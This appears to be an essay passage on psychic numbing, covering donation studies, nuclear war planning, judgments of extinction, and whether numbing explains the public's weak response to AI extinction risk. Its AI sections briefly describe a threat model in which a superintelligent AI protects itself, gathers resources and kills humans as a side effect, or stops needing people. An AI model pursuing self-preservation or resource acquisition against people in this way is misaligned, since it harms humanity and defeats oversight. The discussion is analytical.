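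Later research has given the donation study less support. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) found no sign that people give more to an identified victim, with an effect size of zero to three decimal places. Their study was a conceptual replication, which changes some of the original procedure, so it doesn't prove that the Pennsylvania result was a fluke. But they also reanalysed an earlier collection of studies, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and estimated that the true average effect was close to zero.

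The falling curve is based partly on experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, in which people felt more distress and made larger donations for a single sick child with a name and a photograph than for a group of eight. When other researchers tested this with 1,835 Americans and hypothetical donations, people reported about the same distress and donated about the same amount for one child as for eight.

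There is now little reason to believe that compassion generally falls when there is more than one victim. The evidence for the flattening curve is stronger. People who offer the same sum for eight children as for one are still not responding to the number of victims, and people who judge a rescue without comparing it to others often go by the proportion of those at risk who are saved. But the reversed results for the first camp experiment mean that researchers cannot assume psychophysical numbing occurs in a new setting without testing for it.

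### Nuclear decisions

In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin (2020) apply the curves to leaders who might order a nuclear attack. They call the flattening curve "psychic numbing", dropping the distinction that Slovic and his co-authors had drawn in their footnote. Under the laws of war, an attacker must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive in relation to the military advantage. Slovic and Lin argue that if a million deaths feel much like a hundred thousand, a planner can approve the killing of millions and sincerely believe it is lawful.

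Slovic and Lin's best example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear planning. Between 1955 and 1961, the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million because hydrogen bombs were replacing atomic ones. According to Ellsberg, nobody had concluded that so many more deaths were now necessary. Slovic and Lin also quote General Curtis LeMay, who directed the firebombing of Japanese cities and said afterwards, "Killing Japanese didn't bother me." This example is weaker because a flattening curve implies that the first deaths matter a great deal, and nothing in LeMay's remark suggests that they did.

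Slovic and Lin also offer other explanations for such decisions. Officials may dehumanise the enemy. They may also settle a hard choice by favouring the goal that is easiest to defend, usually national security, and barely think about civilians (the "prominence effect"). Any of these could have led to the same war plan, and the historical record isn't enough to tell them apart.

Slovic and Lin propose mostly procedural remedies. They want leaders to have more time, proper training and a second person who must agree to a launch. They also discuss the negotiation expert Roger Fisher's 1981 proposal to implant the launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that a president would have to kill one person by hand before killing millions. Slovic and Lin would settle for an adviser whose job is to keep raising the human consequences.

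### A defence or a limit

Lifton used psychic numbing to mean a defence against feeling too much, while Slovic used it to mean that feeling fails to grow with the number of victims. A survivor can close off emotionally after seeing a single body. The students who rated the refugee camps were in no danger from the cholera in Zaire, so they had little to defend themselves against.

Lifton's and Slovic's ideas lead to different expectations about vivid images. If Lifton is right, people have the feeling but something holds it back. A vivid image might release it, or might frighten people into closing off further if they see nothing they can do. If Slovic is right, the number of victims never produced the feeling. A picture of one victim should then increase concern with little risk of overwhelming anyone, but that concern may not extend to the others.

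Numbing from fear and insensitivity to large numbers call for different remedies. Lifton wanted people to face their fear and turn it into what he called an "anxiety of responsibility", which leads to action with others. Clearer charts don't help people who are too afraid to look at them. When people's feelings don't keep up with the numbers, it makes more sense to rely less on feelings, by comparing options side by side or fixing rules in advance.

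The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggest that people dampen their feelings for large groups because they expect to be overwhelmed, which would make compassion fade a defence, like Lifton's psychic numbing. However, recent attempts to replicate compassion fade have mostly failed.

### Judging extinction

Both versions of numbing concern people who die or might die. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and the philosopher Derek Parfit devised a way to find out how much weight people give to that loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted it for a survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the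 first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks mainly about the lost future should choose the difference between the second and third.

Only 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans did so. This isn't good evidence of numbness to extinction, because a person who counts every life equally would also choose the first difference, since 80 percent is four times 20 percent. With the square-root curve, the first difference would account for about 89 percent of the total felt loss instead of 80. Both ways of valuing lives lead to the same answer, so the experiment can't detect psychophysical numbing. Slovic and Lin think that lives should count for more as a whole people nears extinction, but they offer that as a view of how people ought to value lives, not as a description of how they do.

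Schubert and colleagues think that people overlook the future because they care so much about the immediate victims, which is nearly the opposite of numbness. In Britain, the share choosing the second difference rose to 44 percent when the victims were zebras, and to 47 percent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The sterilisation result was weaker in the United States and fell just short of statistical significance. A short reminder about long-term consequences raised the British figure to 50 percent, and the promise of an extremely good future raised it to 77 percent.

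Simple neglect is a likelier explanation for why people ignore the future than the one Lifton might have given, that they can't bear the thought of its ending. A defence that strong should not give way when people read one paragraph in an online survey. The majority is also not necessarily mistaken, since philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when happy people never come into existence. Americans in another of the surveys were close to neutral on whether one more happy person makes the world better.

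In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking about scale would change people's priorities. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 percent among American participants and 15 percent among Chinese participants. Most participants thought that extinction would be bad and that humanity could reduce the risk. Yet the Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty and education.

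In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. All the participants then answered the same question about human extinction. Those who had thought about the city first gave a median of 9.5 percent, against 20 percent for the others, so the comparison made them more sensitive to the stakes. But they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education. A separate group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of a disaster by its size, and their priorities were no different from those of people without the training. If insensitivity to large numbers were the main obstacle, these exercises should have changed people's priorities. People may instead give more weight to those who are suffering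 now, a possibility that Coleman and colleagues say they did not rigorously examine.

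## Does psychic numbing explain the weak response to AI extinction risk?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument is that an AI far more intelligent than people, pursuing almost any open-ended goal, might protect itself and gather resources, and humans could die as a side effect. The AI wouldn't need to hate humans. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, points out that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos. Humans were smarter and had other uses for the rhinos' habitat and horns.

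Many people now tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity, but very few have done anything about it. Lifton saw much the same pattern in Americans living under nuclear deterrence, so psychic numbing is an obvious explanation to consider.

### Who has made the claim

Few writers have applied Lifton's term to AI, and most have done so informally, in online essays that use Hiroshima as an analogy. Lifton himself seems not to have addressed the subject. In the 2024 interview, he and colleagues discussed nuclear weapons, climate change and half a century of American wars, but not AI. He did suggest there that the mind has one general area for confronting apocalyptic dangers. In a study he did with Charles Strozier, people had spoken of the nuclear and climate threats almost in the same sentence. He might have thought AI belonged in that area too, but this is a guess. You on AI's online book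 *Robert Jay Lifton — On AI* can't settle the question, because a language model wrote it to simulate his thinking.

Other writers have made similar points without using the term. Tegmark complained that the most influential responses to the danger were "denial, mockery, and resignation". He attributed these partly to salaries that depend on AI and partly to cognitive biases, including the difficulty of fearing something one has never experienced. Much earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that scholars had neglected human extinction partly because the topic is depressing, according to *A detailed critique of one section*, an essay on the psychologist Steven Pinker.

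PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* comes closest to Lifton. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, describes denial and compartmentalization as coping mechanisms that spare people pain but also stop them from acting. But it lists many other obstacles, including the assumption that life will go on as normal, the lack of instinctive fear of software, insensitivity to large numbers, and powerlessness. It also notes that people often become afraid only after thinking about the risk for a long time. Lifton had the opposite experience in Hiroshima, where he was anxious at first but calm within days. Someone who becomes frightened after months of reading may have overcome a defence, or may just have needed months to understand the argument.

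*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) offers another explanation, that information and complexity overwhelm people and institutions until they can no longer make sound decisions, including decisions about existential risks. Overload resembles numbing but calls for nearly the opposite treatment, because an overloaded public needs less information, or at least better-sorted information, whereas Lifton's physicians gave audiences more to take in.

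### What people say and what they do

The strongest case for numbing is based on polls collected in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

Then two insiders issued public warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10 percent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a Public First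 poll of 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and 17 percent called it almost certain.

If their answers are taken at face value, one in six American adults expects AI to destroy humanity. It is hard to see how anyone who fully felt what that meant could go to work as usual. Yet only about three hundred people joined what PauseAI described as the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety. They marched through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

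These figures are hard to compare. SmarterArticles attributes the rise from 53 to 63 percent to the September warnings, but one poll asked how likely destruction was and the other asked how large the risk was. A person can see a moderate risk in something they consider unlikely. The marchers demonstrated in Britain six months before the warnings, while the poll respondents were in America. The essay also contrasts AI with smoking bans and same-sex marriage, where majority opinion led to campaigns with staff and lobbyists, but those campaigns took decades.

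SmarterArticles also makes too much of AI's absence from Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, in which healthcare came first, with 61 percent worrying about it a great deal. Gallup didn't include AI among the sixteen subjects it asked about, so the survey doesn't measure how much people worried about AI.

### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations compete with psychic numbing, and all of them predict little action. They make different predictions about what people believe, how afraid they are, and what would lead them to act.

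| Explanation | Stated risk | Fear | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychic numbing | High | Muted, though distress may break through | Little until feeling returns |
| Disbelief | Low when people must give a number | Little | Little, even when acting is easy |
| Powerlessness | High | Possibly high | Little until some step looks likely to work |
| More pressing worries | Moderate or high | Real, but weaker than fears about health or money | Goes to other causes first |
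| Everyday usefulness | Moderate or high | Mixed with liking for the product | Continued use, and reluctance to accept limits |

Disbelief explains more of the weak response than one would think from the headline figures. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from any cause within a century, and the median answer was 5 percent. The Yahoo question apparently had no time limit, but the gap between the results is still large. Many people who tell a pollster that destruction is "somewhat likely" may not believe it strongly enough to need numbing.

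There is also a good case that powerlessness explains the weak response. In the POLITICO poll, 48 percent thought AI was already good enough and wanted development paused, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. A citizen who wants a pause has no obvious way to bring one about. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that commercial and geopolitical pressure kept any company from pausing alone. If even the people running the companies can't do so, a voter who feels helpless is probably right. Fiske's review of the nuclear surveys also supported the powerlessness explanation.

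Coleman's American participants ranked preventing extinction low, which gives some support to the explanation that people have more pressing worries. AI's usefulness explains the weak response less well. It may explain why people keep using chatbots, but support for a pause suggests that liking the product doesn't stop them from wanting limits on it. Using a chatbot also doesn't show that a person is numb. One user's boycott would barely change the risk, so even a frightened person might see no point in giving it up.

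Numbing differs from the other explanations in its prediction about fear, which has the least evidence. The closest evidence is Pew's tracking of the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI, which SmarterArticles reports rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026. Concern isn't the same as dread, but the trend doesn't suggest that the public is becoming numb. A proper test would give some people a vivid account of the danger and others a step they could take with a real chance of working, and track each person's risk estimates, feelings and later behaviour. If the second group acted without feeling any more than before, powerlessness would be the better explanation. The results would support Lifton's explanation if only the vivid account led people to act, and their feelings changed before their behaviour did.

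### A before-and-after survey

The closest thing to such a test so far was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

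*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The main question asked them to choose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent.

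Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If dread had been keeping the newcomers from accepting the danger, an hour of discussing human extinction seems unlikely to have overcome it, so they may simply not have heard the arguments before.

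But Lifton's numbing blocks feeling, and a person can raise an estimate from 50 to 70 percent without feeling anything. The survey included no questions about fear or about whether anyone went on to write a letter or join a group. There was also no later survey to show whether the new estimates lasted any longer than the attention that *The Day After* had drawn to nuclear war.

The audience was also far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was 50 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, which did not assume unimpeded development, gave a median of 5 percent. The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator ran it themselves. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk, although the survey was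 anonymous.

### The reaction of September 2026

Quite a lot happened among people with power after Coxon and Hubinger's warnings, though SmarterArticles sums up the public response as "Nothing happened." On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match Anthropic's first commitment, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also endorsed the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, but the warnings can't have prompted it because they had announced it five days before Coxon resigned. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon called such fears a hoax.

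This counts against any claim that society as a whole had gone numb, but it is weaker evidence about the public. Executives and legislators can do something about AI, and some acted within days, if only by making promises. People without that power mostly did nothing visible. We would expect this split if powerlessness explained the public's inaction. Numbing could also explain it, but, as with the antinuclear protests, it could equally have explained mass marches.

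Numbing also doesn't explain the timing well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that sensational voices dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. By 2025–2026, in his view, many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities rather than its risks. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has an interest in which views of the risk are considered sensible. Still, politics can explain attention that rises and falls over a couple of years better than numbing can, as Boyer argued about nuclear fear.

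### If the sceptics are right

Calling a calm person numb assumes that there is a danger the person fails to feel, as defenders of nuclear deterrence complained. This assumption was easier to justify for nuclear weapons, because nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but experts disagree about whether AI could ever threaten humanity.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, responded to the warnings from Anthropic's staff by denying that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence, though he thinks that pursuing it can still do harm. Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* quotes sceptics who argue that AI depends on people as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. They think extinction is too unlikely to rank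 with nuclear war as a global priority. Their argument holds only while AI depends on people, and an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would no longer need them.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined such disputes more systematically. It used several language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, including facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AIs as spam filters block junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that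 never fails, and humanity would get no second chance.

Both men considered human extinction unacceptable, and they agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast's debate about extinction as a whole was mainly over forecasts and causal claims.

This makes it harder to diagnose the sceptics with psychic numbing. If LeCun is calm because he expects countermeasures to work, that expectation is enough to explain his calm, and if he turns out to be wrong, he will have made a bad forecast rather than lost the capacity to feel. However, the study covers only the reasons people gave, and a wish not to believe something can shape a forecast. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, took years to accept the warnings. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he said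 it is hard for the ego to accept that one's life's work may be dangerous, and added, "I didn't want to think too much about it."

Some reasons for calm have also weakened. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. That doesn't show that extinction is likely, but people who are calm only because they think powerful AI is decades away should probably reconsider.

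### No Hiroshima

The nuclear comparison does hold in some respects. In both cases humans have made the thing that might kill them all, and most people have to rely on experts to tell them how dangerous it is. When Trump was asked about extinction, he said his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI", which is even something like nuclearism.

Lifton's method began with survivors, and this is where the comparison fails. He told Crawford and Evangelista that survivors can tell what happened "in a deeply believable way". The physicians who lectured on nuclear war could draw on what the bomb had done to Hiroshima's people and hospitals. Nobody can testify to an AI catastrophe of that kind, and even those who expect one struggle to describe it. Tegmark thinks it would most likely be a side effect that people could no more predict than the rhinos could predict their own extinction. Imagining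 the real, in Lifton's sense, requires some facts. Americans living under deterrence had at least seen photographs of nuclear explosions, so with AI it is even harder to tell whether people are suppressing a feeling or nothing has ever aroused it.

In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) rejects the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. He thinks AI will lead people to question their humanity, but does not expect it to destroy them as a bomb would. Someone who shares this view may be deeply troubled by AI and still appear unconcerned in a survey about extinction.

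AI developers who warn about the technology have a precedent in the atomic scientists. Lifton called many of the scientists who had worked with Oppenheimer "prophetic survivors", because they knew what the bomb did to people and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to tell others. Columbia Journalism Review asked the *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, whether AI developers who issue warnings are any different. Mecklin thought their warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start managing the technology. He also mentioned the suspicion that talk of future catastrophe is a distraction.

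The *Bulletin*'s founders gave their warnings after two cities had been destroyed, whereas AI executives are warning about an event that hasn't happened, and they sell the product that might cause it. In the POLITICO poll, only about half of Americans thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them. People who doubt that the warnings are sincere have a reason to stay calm other than psychic numbing.

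### Staff who fear the technology and keep building it

Hubinger thinks AI may well kill everyone, and he works for a company that is building it. Doubling, which Lifton attributed to nuclear planners, doesn't seem to explain this, because a person who doubles keeps the two selves apart. Hubinger stated his fear publicly, under his own name, and said that his employer lacks a plan. He also works on alignment, and a person who expects others to build superintelligence anyway doesn't need a second self to stay and try to make it safer.

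Numbing fits the staff even less well, if Coxon's account is right. Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened", that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. They might still be doubling if they set that fear aside at work, but we can't establish that from one former colleague's description.

A commenter on *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests a simpler explanation. A talent for abstract thinking may help people recognise the risk and also keep them from taking it in emotionally. The field would then attract people who could already keep terrible ideas at an emotional distance before they heard of AI risk. The commenter adds, from personal experience, that such compartmentalization can collapse within months.

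To test for doubling, researchers would have to interview staff repeatedly and at length, as Lifton interviewed survivors, and include people who build more capable systems as well as those who work on safety. Someone who is doubling should judge the work by one standard at the office and another at home, and become distressed when forced to confront both standards at once. If someone has instead stayed for considered reasons, they should give the same account in both places and be able to name the circumstances in which they would resign. Researchers could record those circumstances and, if they occur, see what the person does.
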